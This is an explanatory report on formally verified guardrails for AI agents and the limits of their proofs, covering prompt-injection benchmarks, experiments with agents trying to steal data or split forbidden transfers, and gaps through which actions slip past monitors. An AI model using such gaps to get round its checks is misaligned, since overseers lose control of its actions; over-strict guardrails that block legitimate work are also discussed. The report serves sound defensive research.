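DTap is a platform for attacking AI agents in simulated workplaces. An attacker's instructions can be in the request to the agent (direct prompt injection) or in material the agent reads while working, such as a customer's file (indirect prompt injection). Sankar and colleagues evaluated 2,611 cases from seven of DTap's 14 domains, again with the five Qwen models.

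LEANGUARD with feedback reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. It also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The second fall happened because the researchers gave the agent permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. An agent with those permissions can't book a flight for either an attacker or the customer. In travel, finance and legal work, success on legitimate tasks fell to zero. Agents solved 1,918 legitimate cases without the guardrail but not with it. In 992 of these, LEANGUARD's first intervention was to deny a patient registration, and in 810 it was to stop some other unauthorised change.

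Telecom is the most informative domain because its legitimate tasks rarely change anything. Success on those tasks was nearly the same (75.1% before, 75.3% after), while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that a guardrail whose permissions match the job can be very effective with little loss of success on legitimate tasks. The experiment doesn't show how well LEANGUARD would protect a travel agent that is allowed to book flights. Some attacks on that agent would look much like legitimate bookings, so protection would depend on how well the permissions and confirmations distinguished the two. For this reason, Sankar and colleagues call the 0.0% attack success in such domains an upper bound on protection.

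### Harm without a tool call

Some of DTap's customer service and travel attacks succeed based only on what the agent says in its reply, such as asking for a passport number under a false pretext. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of unguarded episodes and 30.2% of guarded ones (130 of 430).

The medical cases show an even clearer difference between harmful actions and harmful text. Under direct attack, LEANGUARD reduced the attack success rate to zero in three categories, all of which require a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests. Attacks in five other categories still succeeded between 21.4% and 37.0% of the time. These include manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, where an agent can do harm just by writing a bad answer.

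None of this contradicts the soundness theorem, which covers only tool calls. The lost bookings don't contradict it either, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the permissions are adequate for the job. Nor does the approval without a payment limit, because the theorem takes the record of consent as given.

A better proof of the same theorem would not fix any of these failures. The shop would have to add another safeguard before the reply goes out, write better permissions, or collect consent more reliably.

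### Commands that hide what they do

Unlike a refund call, a coding agent's command often doesn't specify its effect, because "run this script" could mean almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a guardrail that runs a command in isolation to find out what it does.

Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the computer's files. It records the command's requests to the operating system, holds outgoing network traffic at a local proxy, and translates both into a set of 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all the command's actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

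The policy attaches labels to files and moves the labels with the data. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the report now carries the inventory's label. A guardrail that checked only the command's text would treat both uploads the same way.

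Sistla and colleagues proved two groups of facts in Lean. The first group is about the policy language, for instance that no added permission can override a required policy and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The second is about the particular 24-rule policy they tested, and includes a proof that, from any starting state and after any number of allowed actions, data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local machine or network. A language model wrote the second group's proofs, which is fine because Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it. These theorems go further in content than LEANGUARD's main theorem, which doesn't establish whether any given policy protects anything.

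The weak point is the translation into abstract actions. If Tether overlooks one of the many ways to copy a file on Linux, the copy won't carry the label, and the theorem will apply to a sequence of actions that didn't happen. The researchers couldn't prove this part correct, so they tested it with generated workflows and a hostile agent. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it had found, including one involving hard links, which give the same file a second name. This is useful evidence, but it comes from only ten tasks, and a single remaining gap would be enough for an attacker.

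On two benchmarks of software work, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that were in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. An attack was in scope if everything the agent did ran in the foreground and belonged to a type of action that Tether models. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other call for a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. One example is an agent that maliciously edits code in a file it has permission to edit. Many other runs involve databases or background processes. Tether can currently stop these only by banning such operations outright.

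Tether's 100% catch rate overstates its advantage over a model-based monitor. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews a coding agent's commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with its default settings and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%, compared with Tether's 4.7%. Tether's rate may also be higher on new work, because the team had refined its policy on benchmark runs until it stopped over-blocking.

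### Why a sound guardrail raises false alarms

Some of Tether's false alarms are unavoidable. When a search command opens every file on the disk, Tether can detect that the command opened a secret file but not whether it used the contents. Tether therefore treats the contents as used, which caused 17 of the 74 errors.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail can be both sound, meaning it blocks every dangerous program, and complete, meaning it blocks only dangerous ones. Anyone could use such a guardrail to decide whether an arbitrary program is dangerous, but no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do. A finite blacklist cannot be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs and the list must omit some.

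The title overstates what this theorem shows, at least for most business agents. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a guardrail can look up whether Davis owns an order and decide exactly whether the refund formula holds or fails. The impossibility matters when the agent can run its own code, because the builder then has to choose between missed attacks and false alarms.

If a guardrail accepts false alarms to avoid missing attacks, it will raise more false alarms per attack when attacks are rarer. Suppose one run in a thousand is an attack, and a guardrail catches every attack but also blocks 4.7% of harmless runs. In a thousand runs, it will block one attack and about 47 harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues raise this problem themselves. An engineer who sees 47 false alarms for each attack may well start approving everything.

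### Tracking where a request came from

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track influence between messages and tool calls instead of files. Their guardrail, FORGE, builds a graph with an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Its policies are written in Datalog, a database language that can follow chains of these arrows to any length and always reaches an answer.

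Suppose an agent reads a vendor's public document that contains hidden instructions, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. A FORGE policy can block the email by forbidding external messages that depend on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The policy would still allow an email based only on the vendor's document.

Palumbo and colleagues argue briefly from their system's design that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee depends on complete mediation and accurate facts, and they don't claim that the policy itself is right. The argument is reasonable, but a reader has to trust that the code matches the description. LEANGUARD's Lean proof removes the need for that trust for its own decision program.

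Missing facts are also more dangerous for a rule that blocks tainted messages than for one that requires an approval, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. A lost approval only leads to a denial, but if FORGE fails to record a link in the graph, a tainted message can look clean.

The experiments show how much the choice of policy matters. The researchers tested two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, using the same guardrail and GPT-4o agent. All the runs below also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

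| Configuration | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, each action checked against what the user asked for | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The stricter policy added almost no security and nearly halved the agent's usefulness. Both policies have the same enforcement guarantee, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. When Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the attack success rates fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks were in the agent's final written reply, as with LEANGUARD.

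FORGE did better than LEANGUARD at preserving useful work on τ²-bench. With three frontier models of early 2026, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airlines and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. The two teams used different models and wrote different rules, so this isn't a fair comparison of the guardrails. But FORGE's results do show that enforcement needn't reduce success. A refusal with an explanation can help a capable agent correct its approach before it makes a mistake that it can't undo.

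### When a language model supplies the logic

In the guardrails so far, people reviewed the rules or tested them at length, and ordinary code supplied most of the facts. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, gave much more of this work to a language model. It reads a safety request in English and writes a Python function to enforce it, together with conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

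$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

The proof shows only that the function matches its conditions. Miculicich and colleagues say that the user has to check by hand whether the conditions match the request. When the guardrail is running, a language model also reads the agent's messages and fills in the function's arguments, and the proof doesn't cover that step. If the model reads Davis's $54.04 refund as $5.40, the verified function will make the correct decision for a $5.40 refund.

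VeriGuard reduced successful attacks on Agent Security Bench to zero with each of four models as the agent. The researchers got the same result by just asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy, but agents completed 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points more of their tasks with VeriGuard.

It isn't clear that the proof produced this advantage, because when the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The experiment is good evidence for careful intervention, since task success depended heavily on how the guardrail responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, blocking the whole action left task success at 38.1%, slightly below the plain model's 40.2%. Halting only the offending tool and asking the agent for a new plan raised it to 63.3%. Ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack, but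 the agent completed no tasks.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claims of the five. Its framework, Executable Proof-Constrained Action (ePCA), requires an agent to express each intended action as logical constraints. An SMT solver checks these against fixed safety axioms, and the framework blocks any action that contradicts the axioms. The researchers treat the language model as a superhuman adversary that knows every rule, but assume that it can't bypass the monitor or tamper with the solver.

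The framework was tested in two scenarios. In one, an agent tried to evade limits on money transfers, for example by splitting a forbidden transfer into steps that look harmless. No attack succeeded, the guardrail blocked no legitimate action, and the core logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In the other, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to steal data from a simulated company and then gave up. These results are encouraging, but two scenarios are weak evidence of how the framework would perform against an adversary of superhuman ability. Such an adversary would presumably look for a mismatch between the constraints and the real action, and the framework assumes there is none.

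Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary safety training must fail under attack because the behaviour of a neural network is undecidable. That doesn't follow, because undecidability means that no single method can settle every case, and a particular model could still be safe. The practical argument for their guardrail, as for the other four, is that a simple external check is much easier to reason about than a model.

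### The five guarantees side by side

| Guardrail | What the guarantee covers | How its authors support it | Important parts outside it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | The program applies any policy as its logic defines it | Lean proof | Policy content, adapter, consent, replies | 33 or more forbidden calls fell to 0; retail success fell by 7.9 points |
| Tether | The policy language behaves as intended, and one policy keeps seven safety properties | Lean proofs | Translation of commands into abstract actions | 344 of 344 in-scope attacks blocked; 4.7% false alarms |
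| FORGE | No action runs if the policy derives a denial | Argument from the design | Policy content, completeness of the event graph, replies | Attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%; task success fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| VeriGuard | Policy code meets its stated conditions | Nagini verifier | The conditions, and the facts a model extracts | 0% attack success, the same as a plain model guardrail |
| ePCA | No action runs if it contradicts the axioms | SMT solver | Match between constraints and real actions | 0 successful attacks in two scenarios |

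The benchmarks, models and attacks behind the last column all differ, so it shouldn't be used to rank the guardrails. The fourth column is more useful to a buyer. A shop with a good order database and a confirmation button could satisfy most of LEANGUARD's assumptions, but VeriGuard's would be harder to satisfy because they require a language model to read every conversation correctly.

### Amazon's products

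Amazon has built several of these ideas into AgentCore, its commercial service for running agents. Amazon Web Services' *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a Policy feature that blocks unauthorised actions with deterministic controls outside the agent's code. According to S&P Global (2026), the feature was still in preview in January 2026, and its policies are written in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules.

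Sistla and colleagues, mostly at Google, note that Cedar has a policy analysis that Amazon has verified in Lean. Cedar also has a compiled engine for production use, which Amazon compares with the Lean specification through differential testing, giving both the same inputs and looking for different answers. The proof is therefore linked to the running program by testing. That's a sensible compromise for a fast commercial service, but the link is weaker than in LEANGUARD, where the theorem is about the same program that makes the decisions.

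Cedar judges each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. A Cedar policy can include "no earlier refund" only if other software looks up the refund history and supplies it as a fact. Dogwood, a newer Amazon system, adds temporal rules over the history of tool calls, so it can express conditions like LEANGUARD's ONCE, but it doesn't attach lasting labels to files. According to Sistla and colleagues at Google, a Dogwood policy can follow confidential data through only a fixed number of copies, and Dogwood offers no proofs about whole sequences of actions. They are describing a competitor's system, and they couldn't run Dogwood's sandbox on their benchmarks because it supports only a restricted shell.

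Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's written answers with rules in formal logic, so they cover some of what tool-call guardrails don't. Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, but that is a best-case measurement, not a theorem, and a shop can't infer from it how often the checks will be right about its own refund policy. The checks also can't catch a false statement about something the rules don't mention.

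Amazon acknowledges two limits of Greenlight, the rule analyser it released in preview in December 2026. The first is that Greenlight's proofs cover only what a company has specified and modelled. If a shop left its store-credit tool out of the model, it could have a valid proof against double refunds while Davis collected one refund in cash and another in store credit. The second is that Strands Box, the sandbox that can enforce Greenlight's rules, may have bugs.

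## What can go wrong after the proof has been checked?

A shop can have a correct, fully checked proof about its refund guardrail and still pay out refunds it shouldn't. The formal policy may omit or misstate a rule. The adapter may give the guardrail false information. An action may reach the payment service without passing through the guardrail. A component of the trusted base, such as the compiler, may have a defect. The theorem doesn't cover harm that involves no tool call, such as the false replies that got past LEANGUARD.

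After such a loss, the theorem usually turns out to be true but narrower than people supposed, though they tend to say that the proof was wrong. The remedy is then to prove a wider theorem or add another safeguard. Occasionally the theorem is false, because it depends on a false axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or because nobody ran the checker and an error went unnoticed. In that case, better checking is needed.

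### The formal policy is wrong

A proof checker confirms that a program satisfies a formula, but not that the formula captures what the shop wants. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. The theorem for one of them, IronFleet, was true but narrower than most readers would expect, because the specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. The proof would have held even for a program that carried out a request twice after the network duplicated a message, an error that could give Mei Davis two refunds.

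Agent policies have similar gaps. In LEANGUARD's customer-service trial, the language-model judge flagged 182 allowed calls. Sankar and colleagues counted 23 transfers to a human agent among them, and their Lean policy has no rule about such transfers. The policy would therefore not stop a shop's AI agent from handing every difficult customer to a clerk.

A rule can also have no effect. Suppose the shop's rule denies a refund on any order marked "REFUNDED", but the database stores the status in lower case, as "refunded". A proof that the guardrail denies a refund on every order marked "REFUNDED" is valid, but the rule never applies to a real order. Engineers call such a result vacuous. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes a search for conditions that no run of the program could reach, in C code that had already passed verification. The search found errors in the specifications, and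 some bugs of this sort had survived for years.

Trying to prove more about a policy is a good way to find mistakes in it. *KVerus* (2026) reports that an automatic proof-writing tool repeatedly failed to show that one step of a locking protocol was safe. The specification turned out to lack two necessary conditions, which a human expert then added. The shop could try to prove that the refunds on an order never exceed its price. That proof would fail with the three-condition rule from the first section, exposing the missing limit on the refund amount.

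### When a language model translates the policy

Human accuracy is not a high standard for writing formal policies. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, cites a study in which researchers and learners made many errors when translating English statements into linear temporal logic, the kind of logic behind LEANGUARD's rules.

Language models also make errors when they write definitions and theorem statements. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise about 30 pages of new cryptography in Lean. The proofs needed little attention because Lean rejects bad ones, but the definitions and theorem statements needed dozens of rounds of human review. Claude consistently had trouble with the order of "for all" and "there exists", and it defined attackers who knew less than real ones would. Dalal doesn't count these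 errors, so the experiment gives no error rate. Newer models may make fewer errors.

The order of quantifiers is easy to overlook and can matter a lot. Suppose the shop wants a single manager to approve all of a customer's refunds in a given week, so that somebody sees the pattern. Let $m$ range over managers and $r$ over that customer's refunds. The shop wants the first of these formulas, and a careless translation produces the second:

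$$\exists m\,\forall r:\ \text{Approved}(m,r) \qquad\qquad \forall r\,\exists m:\ \text{Approved}(m,r)$$

The second formula says only that each refund has some manager's approval. A fraudster could spread twenty refunds across twenty managers and satisfy it.

Byron Cook of Amazon described several remedies in an interview with Software Engineering Daily. One is to have a language model translate the same rule several times and use a theorem prover to check that the results are equivalent. If $A$ and $B$ are two translations, the prover looks for a case on which they disagree:

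$$\exists x:\quad A(x) \neq B(x).$$

Suppose the policy allows returns "within 30 days". If one translation uses "fewer than 30" and another uses "at most 30", the prover will give a return on day 30 as the counterexample. Cook says confidence grows as more translations agree.

Agreement between attempts helps rule out random slips, but not shared misreadings. For example, "within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from delivery, and every attempt might use the order date. With invented numbers, if each attempt independently gets 10% of rules wrong, three attempts will all be wrong on only 0.1% of rules. But if 2% of rules are ambiguous in a way that leads every attempt to the same wrong reading, at least 2% will still be wrong after all three agree.

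Cook's second remedy can catch some of these. Software uses the formula's structure to pick out borderline cases and describes them in plain language to someone who knows the policy but not the logic. One question for the shop's manager might be whether Davis can return a bottle that she ordered 33 days ago and received 29 days ago. The manager would see at once that the rule uses the wrong date. This works less well for omissions. The refund rule never mentions amounts, so questions built from the formula may never cover a $5,404 refund for a $54.04 bottle.

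Cook also suggests replaying past actions whenever someone changes the formula, to see what the new version would have done. Sankar and colleagues showed that this is practical if the guardrail logs the facts behind each decision. Their replay reproduced all 7,720 of LEANGUARD's live decisions on τ²-bench. For the shop, a replay would show which of last month's customers a new rule would have wrongly refused. It can't show an attack that nobody has tried. It also becomes less reliable after the first decision that the new rule changes, because an agent that had received a refusal would have done something different next.

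### The adapter reports something false

A guardrail gets its facts through ordinary code that unpacks messages, queries databases and converts formats. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three systems they studied, and 11 were in code like this, which connects the proved program to the outside world. They found none in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking.

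One of the 11 was in a system called Verdi, which received its commands as text. A client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break followed by a second command, and the server would treat the rest of the name as a separate request. Later reads returned the wrong data. For example, a request for the first item returned the value of the second. A shop would have the same weakness if its adapter copied the customer's "reason for return" into a text record, because a customer could type a line break followed by "confirmed: yes".

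The third system, Chapar, uses an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its programmers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. An old update could therefore arrive again and overwrite a newer one. In a shop's order database, the same bug could change an order from "refunded" back to "delivered", and the guardrail would then allow another refund. The theorems about Verdi and Chapar were true, but the surrounding code did not meet their assumptions about incoming messages.

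It helps when a team writes such assumptions down. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) presents a Lean-checked model of how agents' permissions expire. It explicitly assumes that whoever issues the permissions is honest, and it states that the Lean proof does not show that the approval service keeps its records correctly. It also discloses that the model measures deadlines in whole clock ticks and includes the last one, whereas the running code measures them in nanoseconds and excludes the limit. Right at the deadline, a permission might be valid in the model but expired in the code, or the reverse.

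### An action goes around the guardrail

Complete mediation is hard to establish because it is a claim about every route to the outside world, including routes nobody has thought of. Operating-system researchers met this problem with seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team finished a proof that seL4 could stop separate groups of programs from secretly passing information to each other.

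According to *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), the team had warned in writing that the proof could miss a channel through some part of a processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons discovered one on the same processor platform the proof covered. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably leave a signal there for another.

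The theorem was true of a model of the processor, but the model lacked that piece of state. The team then did further proofs over a more detailed model to check for anything else they had forgotten. Even so, as Böhme points out, the Spectre attack later revealed another leak, caused by processors guessing which instructions will be needed and running them early.

The six unchecked paths in Governed MCP were the same sort of gap in an agent system. For a shop, the forgotten route might be store credit, loyalty points or a price adjustment on an open order. The shop could list the routes and put a check on each, but the proof would not cover any route left off the list. Giving the agent no payment credentials would be safer, because a payment by any route, even a forgotten one, would then fail unless the guardrail signed it.

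### A bug underneath a Lean proof

In April 2026, a blogger tested lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib with a machine-checked proof, and described the results in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents had written the program and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

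The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification wouldn't lead a Claude agent to give up, then had the agent attack the remaining code. In about 19 hours of fuzzing, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that allocates memory for compiled Lean programs.

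To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes, because it needs 24 for its own bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, whole numbers wrap around to zero at $2^{64}$. An attacker can make a 156-byte archive that claims to contain $2^{64}-1$ bytes of data, and the sum then becomes

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes into that space. Data that doesn't fit overwrites neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, a bug that attackers often use to take control of a program. When the blogger wrote, it affected every version of Lean released so far, and a fix was pending.

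A second malicious archive falsely listed the size of its data as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), so lean-zip requested more memory than the machine had and crashed. That bug was in the code that reads archive headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

The compression theorem is still true despite both bugs, but it covers less than the phrase "verified program" suggests, since it leaves out archive headers and assumes the runtime is correct. LEANGUARD also runs as a Lean program, so its proof rests on the same assumption about the runtime. An attacker could exploit the runtime bug only by controlling the size of a memory request, which a carefully written guardrail would not allow. But an overflow inside a guardrail could corrupt its record of past refunds, and no theorem about that record would prevent it.

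### Where CompCert's proof begins and ends

CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs faithfully, has been scrutinised for many years. In early versions, the proof covered only the stages after parsing, the step that turns source code into a tree of nested expressions. Users had to assume that the parser and the rest of this "front end" built the right tree. That assumption proved wrong in 2011, when Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The theorem was true, but it didn't cover the front end, as many people would assume it did. If the front end builds the wrong tree, the proved part translates that tree faithfully and the compiled program is still wrong.

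CompCert's developers have since verified much of the parser. However, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that the verified parser still relies on an unverified "pre-parser" to identify which words are type names. CompCert's release notes for July 2023 list fixes for further problems in the unverified front end.

The proof also stops at a data structure that represents the processor's instructions. Unverified code then prints those instructions as text. Monniaux and Boulmé report that in one variant of CompCert, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. If a guardrail used that instruction to test for earlier refunds, it could block first refunds and allow second ones. Few programs use the instruction, so the bug went unnoticed until random testing exposed it.

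The original theorem also covered only programs compiled all at once, whereas programmers usually compile each file separately and then link the results. Kang and colleagues found two bugs when they extended the proof to separate files. One involved linking, which the theorem, though true, didn't cover. In their example, a program set a variable to 1, changed it to 0 through a pointer defined in another file, and added the variable to itself. The compiled program printed 2 instead of 0. Böhme traces the other bug to an invalid axiom. In that case the proof itself failed, because it depended on a false statement.

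Users can respond by using only the parts of a tool that the proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose core software is compiled with CompCert and strictly avoids the compiler's unproved extensions.

### The dispute over Cryspen

The company Cryspen develops cryptographic software with proofs. Symbolic Software, which had found vulnerabilities in Cryspen's code, published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) on 5 February 2026, criticising Cryspen for advertising its library libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". A week later, in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), it complained that Cryspen had responded by blocking Symbolic Software's GitHub account and closing its proposed fixes.

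Cryspen published its own account, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, on 12 February. In it, Bhargavan (2026) writes that the guarantees cover only the modules Cryspen has verified, and that not all of libcrux is verified yet. Users must also trust the proof tools, the compiler, the system libraries and the handwritten code that connects the modules. Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled program avoids leaking secrets through side channels such as timing.

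Bhargavan also describes the record of HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but bugs in the connecting code were more common, even though that code is only about 1% of the total. For libcrux, Bhargavan acknowledges two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and says that nobody has found a bug in the verified code.

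In *Verification Theatre* (2026, revised several times up to June), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises those four errors. One specification contained the wrong constant, and another left out a required step, so the related theorems were about the wrong mathematics. The third was a false claim that certain twelve-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, were always 0 or 1. It survived because the build process never fully checked the module that contained it. The fourth was an axiom about multiplication that multiplied the first number by itself instead of by the second, which made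 any proof that used it unreliable.

Bhargavan and Kobeissi could both be partly right, because a program can be correct even when its specification is wrong. Bhargavan also wrote months before Kobeissi's final revision. Kobeissi's complaint about the label "formally verified" seems fair, because a customer who reads it will assume that someone has at least run the checker on the proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but judged that Amazon managed them better by stating scope clearly and rechecking proofs automatically.

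The tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into a language suitable for proofs may introduce another gap. According to *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), the translation can distort properties that matter for security. A proof about the translated program might then not apply to the program people run.

### What a second checker adds

Running the checker would have exposed the false claim about twelve-bit numbers. A second checker, written independently, protects against the rarer problem of a bug in the first one. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why this matters for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone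 to read.

Proof checkers have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. They think an honest developer is very unlikely to prove something false by accidentally exploiting such a bug. That reasoning is weaker when a language model writes the proof, because a model that keeps submitting proofs until the checker accepts one might stumble on a bug that no person would. Dalal never caught Claude adding axioms or cheating in other ways, which is encouraging, but that is only one project.

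Bugs in the scripts around a checker can also cause incorrect programs to pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues found two such bugs in IronFleet's verification framework. One appeared when the operating system sent the framework a signal, and the other involved incompatible libraries.

A second checker receives the same theorem and axioms as the first, so it will also accept a valid proof about a refund rule that sets no limit on the amount. It also won't detect an overflow in the runtime.

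### Adding up the risks

The earlier bound on wrongful refunds left out bypasses of the guardrail. To include them, let $B$ be the event that an executed tool call breaks the policy the shop intended. $B$ requires at least one of four failures: a policy error ($P$), an adapter error ($A$), a bypass of the guardrail ($M$, for mediation) or a defect in the trusted base ($T$). In symbols,

$$B \subseteq P \cup A \cup M \cup T.$$

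For any two events $X$ and $Y$,

$$\Pr(X \cup Y) = \Pr(X) + \Pr(Y) - \Pr(X \cap Y) \le \Pr(X) + \Pr(Y),$$

because adding the two probabilities counts the overlap twice. Applying this repeatedly gives the union bound:

$$\Pr(B) \le \Pr(P) + \Pr(A) + \Pr(M) + \Pr(T).$$

The failures don't have to be independent, which is useful because one careless database change could both make the adapter produce errors and open a new route around the guardrail.

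Suppose, purely for illustration, that the four probabilities for a typical refund request are $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-7}$. Their sum is 0.0012001, so a million requests would lead to at most about 1,200 wrongful refunds on average. The shop could try to improve any of the four:

| Improvement | Upper bound per million requests |
|---|---:|
| None | 1,200.1 |
| Make the trusted base perfect | 1,200.0 |
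| Halve the adapter's errors | 1,150.1 |
| Halve the policy's errors | 700.1 |

A perfect trusted base, with the compiler, runtime and processor all proved correct, would lower the bound by less than 0.01%. Spending an afternoon reading the refund policy with the staff who handle complaints would probably help more.

The original proof was still useful, because without it the sum would need a fifth term for mistakes in the guardrail's own decision program. Murray and van Oorschot quote a similar assessment of seL4, whose proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and let reviewers concentrate on the assumptions.

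Real figures for the four terms are hard to get. Murray and van Oorschot warn that numerical estimates for such assumptions are unreliable without a lot of data. The bug counts from Fonseca and colleagues give some support for paying the most attention to the code around a proof, but a bug count isn't a probability of failure. Their study also left out operating systems and hardware, so it provides little evidence of how small the last term is.

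As with the adapter's errors, an average over ordinary traffic doesn't apply to an attacker, who can trigger a known defect every time. A shop should therefore fix a known defect in its trusted base immediately, however small the average risk looks. The calculation is only a reason not to pay for a deeper proof of the compiler while the refund policy still doesn't limit the amount.

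## When are testing and statistics good enough?

The four probabilities in the last calculation were only illustrations. A shop can replace some of them with measurements by running its guardrail and adapter many times and counting the mistakes. This works well when the shop can tolerate a modest failure rate and nobody is trying to cause failures, but badly when the acceptable rate is extremely low or an attacker can search for a request that gets through.

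### The rule of three

Suppose each refund request has the same small probability $p$ of causing a wrongful refund, independently of the others. Then the probability that $n$ requests in a row cause no wrongful refunds is $(1-p)^n$.

If $p$ were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any $p$ that would give the observed run less than a 5% chance. The largest $p$ that survives satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

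$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ independent trials without a failure. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests go wrong, the shop needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the shop would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

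At 500 refund requests a day, the shop would collect 30,000 in two months. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one wrongful refund every 20 days. If each cost as much as Mei Davis's bottle, the shop would lose about $1,000 a year, which many shops could accept.

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of running for $t$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the same steps give $\lambda \approx 3/t$. To establish a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

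### Why tests can't establish extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

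$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a thousand hours without a failure, an observer can therefore give even odds that the system will survive the next thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance that it will survive the next million. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first watch a billion hours without a failure.

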